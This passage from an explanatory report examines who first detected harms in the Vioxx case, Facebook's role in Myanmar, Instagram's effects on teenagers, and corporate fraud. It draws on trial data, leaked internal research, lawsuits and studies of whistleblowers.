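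Naproxen might still have explained part of the gap, and chance could have exaggerated it, since the trial had only 24 heart attacks. Some independent experts took the naproxen explanation seriously. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told an FDA meeting in February 2001 that the data suggested, "at least in part", that naproxen had a protective effect. Shari Targum, who reviewed the trial for the FDA, pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial supported this explanation. She added that naproxen looked like the better choice for the heart whichever explanation was right.

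### From the FDA's files to a warning label

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and asked its outside advisers about them on 8 February 2001. The advisers agreed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach and wanted doctors to know about the heart attacks. Berman faults them for not insisting on a new trial to settle the question. But the FDA published its reviewers' analyses for the meeting, so researchers outside Merck could see the fuller data.

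Three of them used it that August in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), all at the Cleveland Clinic, found that the risk of a serious cardiovascular event in VIGOR was 2.38 times as high on Vioxx as on naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, so they also compared its Vioxx patients with placebo patients from four earlier trials of aspirin. The placebo patients had heart attacks at a rate of 0.52% a year, compared with 0.74% on Vioxx. This comparison was weaker because the VIGOR patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart disease. The three cardiologists called for a trial designed to measure the danger.

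Merck never completed such a trial. A Merck slide prepared for senior executives and quoted at the Senate hearing stated that there was "no compelling marketing need for such a study" and that the "implied message is not favorable".

Doctors who criticised the drug also met resistance. Merck had paid for lectures by Singh, and when the company would not send him more VIGOR data, he added a slide of a man hiding under a blanket. Singh testified that Merck warned him of serious consequences and that Louis Sherwood, a Merck executive, complained about him to his superiors at Stanford. James Fries, a Stanford professor, then wrote to Merck's chief executive. The threats stopped at once, and Singh said Merck answered his requests for data promptly from then on.

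In September 2001 the FDA told Merck that its claim of a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" was "simply incomprehensible". The following month the agency sent a proposed label with heart warnings. Scolnick wrote to a colleague the same evening, "Be assured that we will not accept this label". The FDA had to negotiate the wording. The new label, the first binding action on the heart risk, appeared on 11 April 2002, about 22 months after the agency received the trial results. It described the heart attacks under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings". David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, testified that the label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

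Two other sets of results show that people at Merck had information that outsiders lacked. The first came from a trial called Advantage, in which a 73-year-old woman taking Vioxx died in 1999. Eliav Barr, the Merck scientist who had to classify her death, thought a heart attack was the most likely cause but offered to call it unknown. His superior preferred "unknown cause of death so that we don't raise concerns". Merck later said the concern was having to explain why it had not identified a heart attack sooner. Doctors who testified for patients suing Merck argued that counting this one death as a heart attack would have made the difference between Vioxx and naproxen statistically significant.

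The second set came from two placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found that Merck's own analysis of April 2001 had shown significantly more deaths on Vioxx. Merck did not promptly publish this or disclose it to the FDA, according to a summary in *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010). The new label cited the Alzheimer's trials as showing no increase in heart attacks. Kronmal had seen the documents while working for a lawyer suing Merck. That gave him a reason to look for fault, but he also reanalysed the raw data Merck had submitted to the FDA.

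### Graham's study and the withdrawal

Graham worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, which monitors medicines after approval. After reading the VIGOR article, he arranged a study with Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California. He and his colleagues used the records of 1.39 million members, including 26,748 who had taken Vioxx. Compared with people on Celebrex, a rival COX-2 drug, those taking more than 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day had 3.7 times the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death. Those on lower doses had 1.5 times the risk.

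Graham concluded in August 2004 that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He testified that his superiors threatened to stop him presenting the study unless he changed that conclusion. One of them called the study "nothing more than a scientific rumor", according to emails described in KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. Kweder said the agency had raised normal scientific questions and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. Graham presented the work in France in August, about five weeks before the withdrawal. He was an outsider to Merck, but he met resistance from his own agency.

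He estimated from the study that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. When he applied the risks from Merck's own trials to everyone who took the drug, he got 88,000 to 139,000. The higher range assumes that ordinary users faced the same added risk as the trial participants.

APPROVe, the trial that ended sales of Vioxx, was meant to find another use for the drug. Merck tested whether taking 25 milligrams a day for three years would stop growths called polyps from returning in the colon. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,600 people to Vioxx or a placebo. In the first results, 3.5% of the Vioxx group had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of the placebo group. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, put the excess at 16 per 1,000 patients. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because nobody in the placebo group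 was taking it.

Singh called the discovery a lucky break because the trial was not designed to measure heart risk. Kweder gave the FDA more credit because it had required Merck to monitor heart problems in all its long trials. The board overseeing patient safety recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx about a week after learning the results.

### How early the risk was detectable

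A cumulative meta-analysis can show when scattered results became persuasive. Researchers combine the earliest trials, then add the others in order of date, recalculating the result each time. They can then see what someone with all the data at any earlier point would have known.

In 2009 Joseph Ross, of Mount Sinai School of Medicine, and his colleagues did this with 30 placebo-controlled trials covering 20,152 people. They counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots. The 95% confidence interval in the table is the range of risks reasonably compatible with the data. If it extends below 1, the data could also fit no increase in risk.

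| Data available by | Relative risk on Vioxx | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93–5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00–1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07–1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16–1.76 |

The estimated risk fell after 2000, but the evidence for it became stronger because the range around the estimate narrowed. In December 2000 chance was still a plausible explanation. By June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, the result was on the usual borderline of statistical significance. A single borderline result would have been a good reason to warn patients and start a dedicated trial, especially since nearly 30 other painkillers of this kind were on sale. It would not have been proof, because checking data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely.

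Jüni and colleagues found an earlier signal by counting only heart attacks and including trials against other painkillers. By the end of 2000, the relative risk of heart attack was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). But much of that evidence came from VIGOR, and the estimate from placebo trials alone was close to 1 and very imprecise. Their early date therefore depends on rejecting the explanation that naproxen protected against heart attacks, whereas Ross's analysis does not.

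Outsiders could not have done Ross's calculation in 2001. His team had the trial data only because it had come out in lawsuits, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. Merck ran the trials and could have pooled the results as each one finished.

Patients and their doctors had little chance of noticing the pattern, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) compared two sources of data, one of them a World Health Organization database of side effects that doctors, patients and companies had chosen to report. That database gave no signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93% of the heart attacks eventually reported had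 happened before then, but nobody had reported them as possible side effects at the time.

The other source was medical records from four European countries, which showed a signal in the third quarter of 2000. The researchers had not adjusted these figures for other differences between patients, so part of the early signal may have been false. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by testing whether British patients were more likely to be taking Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure than the same patients had been some months earlier. This method revealed the risk within two years of the drug's launch, while a conventional case-control study needed three.

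### Merck's defence

Merck rejected Ross's analysis as unreliable. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*, the company said it first saw a difference in a placebo-controlled study when the APPROVe results arrived in September 2004, and that it withdrew the drug within a week. It also said it had studied about 10,000 patients before approval and continued to monitor the drug afterwards. Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false".

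Merck's quick withdrawal of the drug and its disclosure of the late VIGOR heart attacks to the FDA support its case. Several studies of patients' records had also found no added risk. But unless the claim about placebo-controlled studies refers only to heart attacks and strokes, it is hard to reconcile with the company's April 2001 analysis, which found more deaths overall among Alzheimer's patients on Vioxx than among those on placebo.

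Lawyers for people who had taken Vioxx found it much harder to prove that the drug had caused a particular heart attack. In 2005 the first jury awarded a Texas widow $253 million, but Merck won 12 of the next 17 verdicts. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining claims, which came from about 50,000 people. The lawsuits also made about 20 million pages of Merck's documents public.

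## Social media and the companies' unpublished research

Merck ran the Vioxx trials, so it could learn things about the drug that patients and their doctors could not. Social media companies have a similar advantage because they record what people do on their platforms and can change the product for some users and compare them with the rest. Outsiders still gave the first known warnings about two serious harms. Starting in 2012, activists in Myanmar told Facebook that hatred was spreading on its platform, and doctors publicly linked social media to teenage depression ten years before Facebook's own research leaked. Facebook, which also owns Instagram, renamed itself Meta in October 2021.

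### Warnings from Myanmar

In 2012, 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The next year the government opened the phone market to foreign companies. SIM cards that had cost more than $200 soon sold for as little as $2. Phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and many people used no other site.

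In June 2012, riots in western Myanmar between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, killed at least 80 people. False rumours and calls to kill Muslims spread on Facebook, where anyone who read Burmese could see them. Local digital rights activists, who used Facebook themselves, began warning the company that November. They later listed their warnings in *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022).

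| Date | Who gave the warning | Whom they reached | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 and October 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of the local technology group MIDO | Policy executives at conferences in Baku and Bali | Did not answer follow-up emails |
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker at Stanford | Elliot Schrage, a vice-president | Referred her to other staff, including a team that worked on bullying |
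| March 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher in Yangon, introduced by Susan Benesch of Harvard | Staff on a group call | Helped to translate the tool for reporting posts |
| March and May 2015 | Schissler, then the technology entrepreneur David Madden | Staff at headquarters in California | Translated its rules and added a few Burmese-speaking reviewers |
| September 2017 | Victoire Rio, of Madden's technology hub Phandeeyar | Staff, by email | Barely replied |

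The activists wrote their list years later and had an interest in showing they had been right. But Reuters saw emails and messages that support several entries, and Facebook has not disputed that people warned it.

Facebook mostly attributed the problem to users who behaved badly or did not report enough. The activists repeatedly replied that organised groups with political aims were behind the posts. When a Facebook employee asked Schissler whether he thought a genocide of the Rohingya was possible, he said yes.

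Facebook had the posts but very few reviewers who could read Burmese. In 2014 it had one, a contractor in Dublin, and in 2015 it had about four for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. The new reporting tool therefore sent complaints to people who could not deal with them. In one case, activists complained for six weeks about a post that showed a photograph of an aid worker and called the worker a traitor. A Facebook employee explained that reviewers had rejected the complaint because the user had reported the photograph and not the words above it.

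Myanmar's government was worried too. In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman set off riots in Mandalay, and two men died. Officials briefly blocked Facebook and asked a consultant to contact the company.

The army attacked Rohingya villages in late 2016 and again from August 2017, after militants had raided security posts. About 700,000 Rohingya fled the country. During both periods Facebook relied on the activists to find dangerous posts. It usually removed the copy they had reported and left the duplicates up. On 9 September 2017 Rio warned that messages spreading on Facebook Messenger could cause violence across the country. She learned only in December that her warnings had reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. He later credited the company's systems with stopping such messages, but apologised after six local groups replied, "We believe your system,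 in this case, was us".

### What Facebook conceded about Myanmar

In August 2018 Mia Garlick, Facebook's Asia-Pacific policy director, told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond" to civil society and academics in Myanmar. That month UN investigators published their first findings on the atrocities there, and Facebook banned 20 people and organisations linked to the country's military, including the army chief.

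Facebook also paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) drew on interviews with about 60 people there. BSR found that people had used Facebook to incite violence and that posts "have been linked to offline violence". It acknowledged that civil society groups had raised concerns since 2012. In Facebook's announcement of the assessment, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) plainly admitted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent such abuse.

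*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that BSR looked mainly to the future and hardly examined Facebook's contribution to the atrocities. BSR had said that it was not investigating past violations and that nobody fully understood how posts led to violence. BSR's assessment is good evidence that outsiders warned Facebook early, but it cannot show how much violence an earlier response would have prevented.

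Facebook could have hired more reviewers for Myanmar sooner. By November 2018 it had 99 who spoke the country's languages. In the third quarter of that year, its staff and software found 63% of the hate speech it acted on there before any user reported it, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017.

### Early warnings about teenagers

Social media's harm to teenagers is harder to recognise, because depression is common at that age and has many causes. "Harm" can also mean several things, including bullying, sexual approaches by adults, posts that encourage self-harm, worry about looks, and use that a teenager cannot control.

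Parents saw individual cases first. Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself in October 2006 after a boy she knew through the social network MySpace turned on her. The boy's account was fake, and an adult neighbour had helped run it. Her parents' story became national news in November 2007. It was a clear public warning about bullying, but one case could not show whether social media made teenagers in general more depressed.

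The earliest prominent warning about depression came from doctors. In a 2011 report for the American Academy of Pediatrics, Gwenn O'Keeffe and Kathleen Clarke-Pearson described "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a great deal of time on social media. Critics replied that the few studies behind the term showed only that depression and heavy use were correlated. In 2013 the psychologists Marika Tiggemann and Amy Slater reported that Australian girls with Facebook profiles worried more about their bodies than girls without them. Their survey couldn't show that Facebook caused the worry either, since girls who already worried about their looks might have been more eager to join.

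The warnings reached a much wider audience in 2017. Britain's Royal Society for Public Health asked 1,479 people aged 14 to 24 to rate five platforms, and they rated Instagram worst for mental health. The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in *The Atlantic* that smartphones and social media explained a sharp rise in teenage depression since about 2012. An insider, Facebook's first president Sean Parker, spoke out that November, six years after the paediatricians. He said that only God knew what the site was doing to children's brains.

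In January 2019 Ian Russell, a British father, said Instagram had helped kill his daughter Molly, who had died at 14 after viewing many posts about suicide and self-harm. A coroner concluded in 2022 that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

### The research Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook who worked on election misinformation. Before she left in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the US financial regulator, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* published its article on Instagram and teenagers that September. Haugen made public the harm her colleagues had found, but she had not studied teenagers herself.

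The best-known studies dated from 2019 to 2021. For a "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive" in 2019, researchers surveyed teenagers and interviewed 40 young Instagram users in Britain and the United States, according to *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms*, a collection of the leaked slides. One slide was titled with the finding that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Another slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

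A second survey covered 22 kinds of personal difficulty in six countries. Respondents who had experienced a problem in the past 30 days said whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. In February 2021 another team reported a survey of 50,590 users in ten countries about comparing their looks with other people's. According to Fairplay's summary, *Research on Instagram and teens*, the leaked research on appearance found that 34% of teenage girls felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect on Instagram, compared with 23% of all users. Researchers also found that 32% of teenage girls felt bad about their appearance independently of Instagram.

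In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Meta objected to how the *Journal* had read these studies (Raychoudhury, 2021). Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, wrote that among girls who already had trouble with body image, 22% said Instagram made it better and 45.5% said it had no effect, which leaves about a third who said it made things worse. For 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

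The company was right that "one in three teen girls" meant one in three of those who had reported a problem, although the misleading phrase came from its own researchers' slide. Some samples were also tiny. In its notes on the slides, published as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, Facebook said that fewer than 150 teenage girls across the six countries had answered the questions on body image. Even with a random sample of 150, a result of 32% could reflect a true figure from about 25% to 40%. For the Deep Dive survey, researchers had emailed only users with up-to-date addresses, so the respondents did not represent all teenage users.

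A poor sample can hide harm as easily as exaggerate it, so these flaws do not make Instagram look any safer. The most basic problem is that the researchers asked people what had caused their feelings. A girl may not know whether Instagram, school or something else made her unhappy. This equally weakens the finding that Instagram harmed a third of the girls with body image problems and the finding that it helped with loneliness.

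### Arturo Béjar's message

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015. After he left, his teenage daughter told him that strangers were sending her sexual messages on Instagram. He returned in 2019 as a consultant on users' well-being. He had first learned of the harm as a parent, and he used his position inside the company to find out how common it was.

Instagram usually measured how often people saw posts that broke its rules, but Béjar wanted it to ask users what had happened to them. Staff asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience in a survey called BEEF, for "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework". About one in eight respondents under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days.

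The two measures can differ widely for the same events. Suppose eight teenagers each see 1,000 posts and messages in a week, and one of the 8,000 is a sexual advance. About 0.01% of the items are harmful, but one in eight of the teenagers has experienced a sexual advance.

On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other leaders about this gap, including the survey's figures and his daughter's experiences. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, replied with sympathy, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, met with him. Zuckerberg did not answer. Béjar went public in November 2023, when he spoke to the *Journal* and testified to a Senate subcommittee.

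Béjar later tested Instagram from outside the company. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), he and academic researchers tried 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged that only eight worked fully. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. At a trial in August 2026, Béjar testified that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

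### The disclosures of 2025

In September 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about virtual reality, in which people wear headsets and meet as animated figures. The employees alleged that company lawyers had screened, altered or blocked research on children's safety.

In a 2023 interview in Germany, a mother told Meta's researchers that she did not let her sons talk to strangers in virtual reality. Her older son then said that adults had repeatedly made sexual approaches to his brother, who was under ten. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, said his boss ordered the recording and notes deleted. He and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, later testified to the Senate. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including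 youth safety, since 2022. The number of studies does not show whether lawyers removed particular findings. The boys knew what had happened before their mother or Meta did, though one family's account does not show how common such approaches were.

Evidence from a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other companies became public in November 2025. It included a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025), people who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". The school districts allege that Meta then ended the work instead of publishing it. One employee compared keeping quiet to the conduct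 of tobacco companies.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had dropped the study because its method was flawed, TechSpot reported. He argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up. The objection is fair, because participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook, unlike patients who take a placebo without knowing it. But nearly every experiment of this kind has the same flaw, and Meta could have published the result with that caveat.

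The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Project Mercury would not have provided that figure, because it measured the effect of a week without Facebook, not the effect of Instagram on girls. Reuters corrected its report to remove a reference to Instagram.

### What internal data can and cannot show

Outside researchers usually ask people how long they spend on social media and how they feel. People estimate their time badly, and researchers cannot tell from the answers what they saw. A company has exact records of how long its users spent and what they saw. It can also change the product for a randomly chosen group of users, so that the group does not otherwise differ systematically from the rest.

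Instagram used this method for BEEF. It gave the survey to ordinary users and to a "holdout" group that had not received certain new features, so that comparing the groups would show the features' effects. In an internal explanation that later became a court exhibit, Instagram staff wrote that without such a control group it was "impossible to determine causality" from their other data.

Facebook and Instagram ran another experiment, Project Daisy, to see whether hiding the number of likes on a post would make teenagers less anxious. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes a version in which people could see the likes on their own posts but not on anyone else's. The company found no change in its overall measures of well-being. Outsiders could not have run this test at full scale. The result counted against a popular theory of how Instagram does harm, and it shows that unpublished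 research can be reassuring as well as alarming.

Internal experiments have limits too. They tend to last weeks, while a teenager may use an app for years. They depend on what users say about their feelings, and a company's surveys normally leave out people who don't use the product. They also can't easily measure effects on a whole group. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may miss her friends' plans, but if her whole class quit, the friends might make plans another way. An experiment on individuals would show that quitting made her lonelier, even if the class would be happier without the app.

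### The dispute over causation

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, published the best-known argument that the effects are small in 2019. They analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes was linked to well-being almost as strongly.

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, and Twenge replied that this figure combined boys with girls, and social media with television and other screens. Haidt puts the correlation between heavy social media use and poor mental health among girls at about 0.15 to 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences it explains, so his figures correspond to 2–4%, or five to ten times the earlier figure. The correlation doesn't show that social media causes poor mental health, since unhappiness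 may lead girls to spend more time online.

Luca Braghieri and two other economists got around this problem by using the way Facebook opened to American colleges, one after another, between 2004 and 2006. They compared students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with mental health at colleges still waiting for it. In 2022 they reported that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. During the rollout, Facebook was a much simpler site, and its users were college students rather than younger teenagers.

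Hunt Allcott and other economists paid people to close their accounts in 2018, two years before Project Mercury, and published the results. In 2020 Allcott and a larger team ran two more experiments with Meta's cooperation, in the weeks before the US presidential election. The table gives each change in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another.

| Experiment | Time without the platform | Compared with | Improvement in well-being |
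|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Four weeks | People who kept using it | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | Six weeks | People who stopped for one week | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | Six weeks | People who stopped for one week | 0.041 |

These effects are small for an average person but could matter across a population. If 15% of a large group were depressed and everyone's mood improved by 0.041 standard deviations, the share would fall to about 14%. All the participants were adults, and the Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, though the researchers treated that result as exploratory.

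Reviews of the evidence have not settled the matter. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed breaks from social media of a day or less, when people may miss their phones, with longer breaks, which tended to help. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in December 2023 that existing studies did not show that social media changed teenagers' health across the population, though it found that social media could harm some of them.

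Meta now points out that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, while their use of social media held steady or rose. This counts against the claim that social media causes most teenage depression. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because the pandemic was ending in those years and many other things changed.

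The evidence is strongest for specific dangers, such as sexual approaches and posts about self-harm, where a victim or a parent can identify what happened. The better experiments suggest that social media slightly worsens adults' mood on average, but nobody has run a comparable large experiment on young teenagers.

### Trials, settlements and laws

American law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Families and states therefore sued over the platforms' design, such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds, and over the companies' public statements.

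On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found against Meta in the state's case over harm to children. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. In June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies had harmed one person, so its verdict does not settle what social media does to teenagers on average.

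In August 2026 the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Later that month Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion, about a twelfth of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. The settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland after about a week. The states had begun investigating after the *Journal* published Haugen's documents. Meta also agreed to cap the time teenagers can spend on its apps each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours, check ages more strictly and limit the display of likes. Meta said it was building on its long-standing efforts to support teenagers.

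In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay an even larger award, $25 billion, for a different harm: deceiving Facebook users, mainly about the privacy of their data (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta said it would appeal.

The second Los Angeles trial ended before a jury could decide it. Two teenagers blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and Meta settled with the second teenager on 30 October, two days after jury selection began, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November. Thousands of similar lawsuits were still pending. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

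Some governments had acted before the verdicts. In July 2025, 14 years after the American paediatricians' warning, British law began requiring platforms to keep posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders away from children. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms. Companies that do not take reasonable steps to keep them off face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The next month Britain's House of Lords voted 261 to 150 for a similar ban, which sent the proposal to the House of Commons.

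## Who detects harm in larger sets of cases

Outsiders gave the first known warnings about leaded gasoline, cigarettes, CFCs and social media, and insiders gave the first about Vioxx. These five cases are a weak basis for a general rule because they became famous when the harm grew large, so they leave out any product that a company quietly dropped after an employee complained. Larger collections also have gaps, but researchers chose the cases by stated rules, which makes it easier to work out what is missing. The most careful work is on corporate fraud, because lawsuits provide a starting list of cases.

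### Who reveals corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to establish who first exposed each large corporate fraud in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them. Law firms look for a reason to sue whenever a share price drops sharply, so few serious frauds were likely to be missing. They kept the 501 suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits settled for less than $3 million and a few special types, which left 216. Companies almost never admit wrongdoing when they settle, so these are, strictly speaking, alleged frauds.

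For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles. A law student and at least one of the economists separately decided who had exposed the fraud, and a year later the economists classified every case again. They looked for the person or organisation that had started the scandal, which was often not the one newspapers called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous as the whistleblower at the energy company Enron, but the economists credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, which had questioned Enron's accounting eight months before any employee spoke out. They credited journalists only when the article did not attribute the information to anyone else. Employees may have secretly tipped off some of those journalists, so the study may undercount employees.

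A company's own managers or board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, and the shares in the table cover only the rest. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) used 230 cases in an early working paper and published the final article in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The article's figures here come from its October 2009 manuscript.

| Who revealed the fraud | 2007 working paper | 2010 article |
|---|---|---|
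| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 16% | 13% |
| Media | 14% | 13% |
| Financial analysts | 14% | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% | 11% |
| Short sellers | 6% | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% | 7% |
| Others, such as customers and law firms | 11% | 11% |

The largest change is for short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. They have good reason to hide their role, so the economists looked for unusually heavy bets against a company just before its fraud came out. Using this test in the article, they reassigned 17 cases to short sellers. That figure is less certain than the others because nobody saw these investors pass on a warning.

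Employees were the largest single group in both versions, but they revealed fewer than one in five of these frauds. The insiders' share depends heavily on who counts as an insider. Employees revealed 26 of all 216 frauds, or 12%. Including auditors, who are contractors paid by the company, and the companies themselves raises the total to 106, or 49%. But most companies that revealed their own fraud did so after a change of management or a financial crisis, which is different from a warning by someone who had noticed a problem.

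Employees also took longer to reveal fraud than some other groups did. In the 2007 version, the typical fraud revealed by an employee had lasted 20.9 months, compared with 13.3 months for industry regulators and 9.1 months for analysts and short sellers. Employees may have hesitated to report, or they may have caught frauds that everyone else had missed.

Financial rewards clearly made employees more likely to reveal fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). Three of the employees who sued under the act received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

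Legal protection had no visible effect. After the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 forbade companies to dismiss staff for reporting accounting fraud, the share of cases detected by employees fell from 18% to 13%. There were only 38 later cases, so the fall could easily be chance. It also partly reflects better work by auditors, whose share rose from 6% to 24%.

Employees played a bigger role in a newer and much larger survey. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). ACFE found that 55% of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds. Internal audits, also the work of insiders, exposed roughly another 15%.

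CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* (2026) notes that staff commit occupational fraud and that the association's own members had investigated the cases. These frauds differ from harm to customers because the employer is usually the victim, so it wants to hear about the theft. It may not want to hear from an employee that its product is hurting customers.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

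Studies that start with whistleblowers give very different results. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one by Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%) were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

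At least 27 of the 30 people (90%) worked for the organisation they exposed. The only two definite outsiders were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who investigated water pollution by a Californian utility. Nobody knows whether the anonymous source of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, was an insider. Half of the 30 reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it.

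Beri and Baker point out that their sample leans towards famous people whose reports succeeded. They wanted to learn what encourages and deters whistleblowers, so it made sense to start with whistleblowers. Because of that choice, their 90% figure does not measure how often insiders are the first to find a harm.

### Why 17% and 90% can both be right

Dyck and colleagues started with frauds and asked who had revealed them. Beri and Baker started with whistleblowers and asked where they had worked. The answers can differ greatly even when they describe the same events, as these invented numbers show:

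| Who found the harm first | Harms (invented) | Finders on a list of whistleblowers (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 20 | 9 |
| Outsiders | 80 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 10 |

In the example, insiders found 20% of these harms but make up 90% of the list. An insider who finds a harm has a 45% chance of getting onto the list, and an outsider has a chance of about 1%. People rarely use the word "whistleblower" for a scientist who publishes a paper or an inspector who writes a report. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who warned about CFCs, are remembered as chemists.

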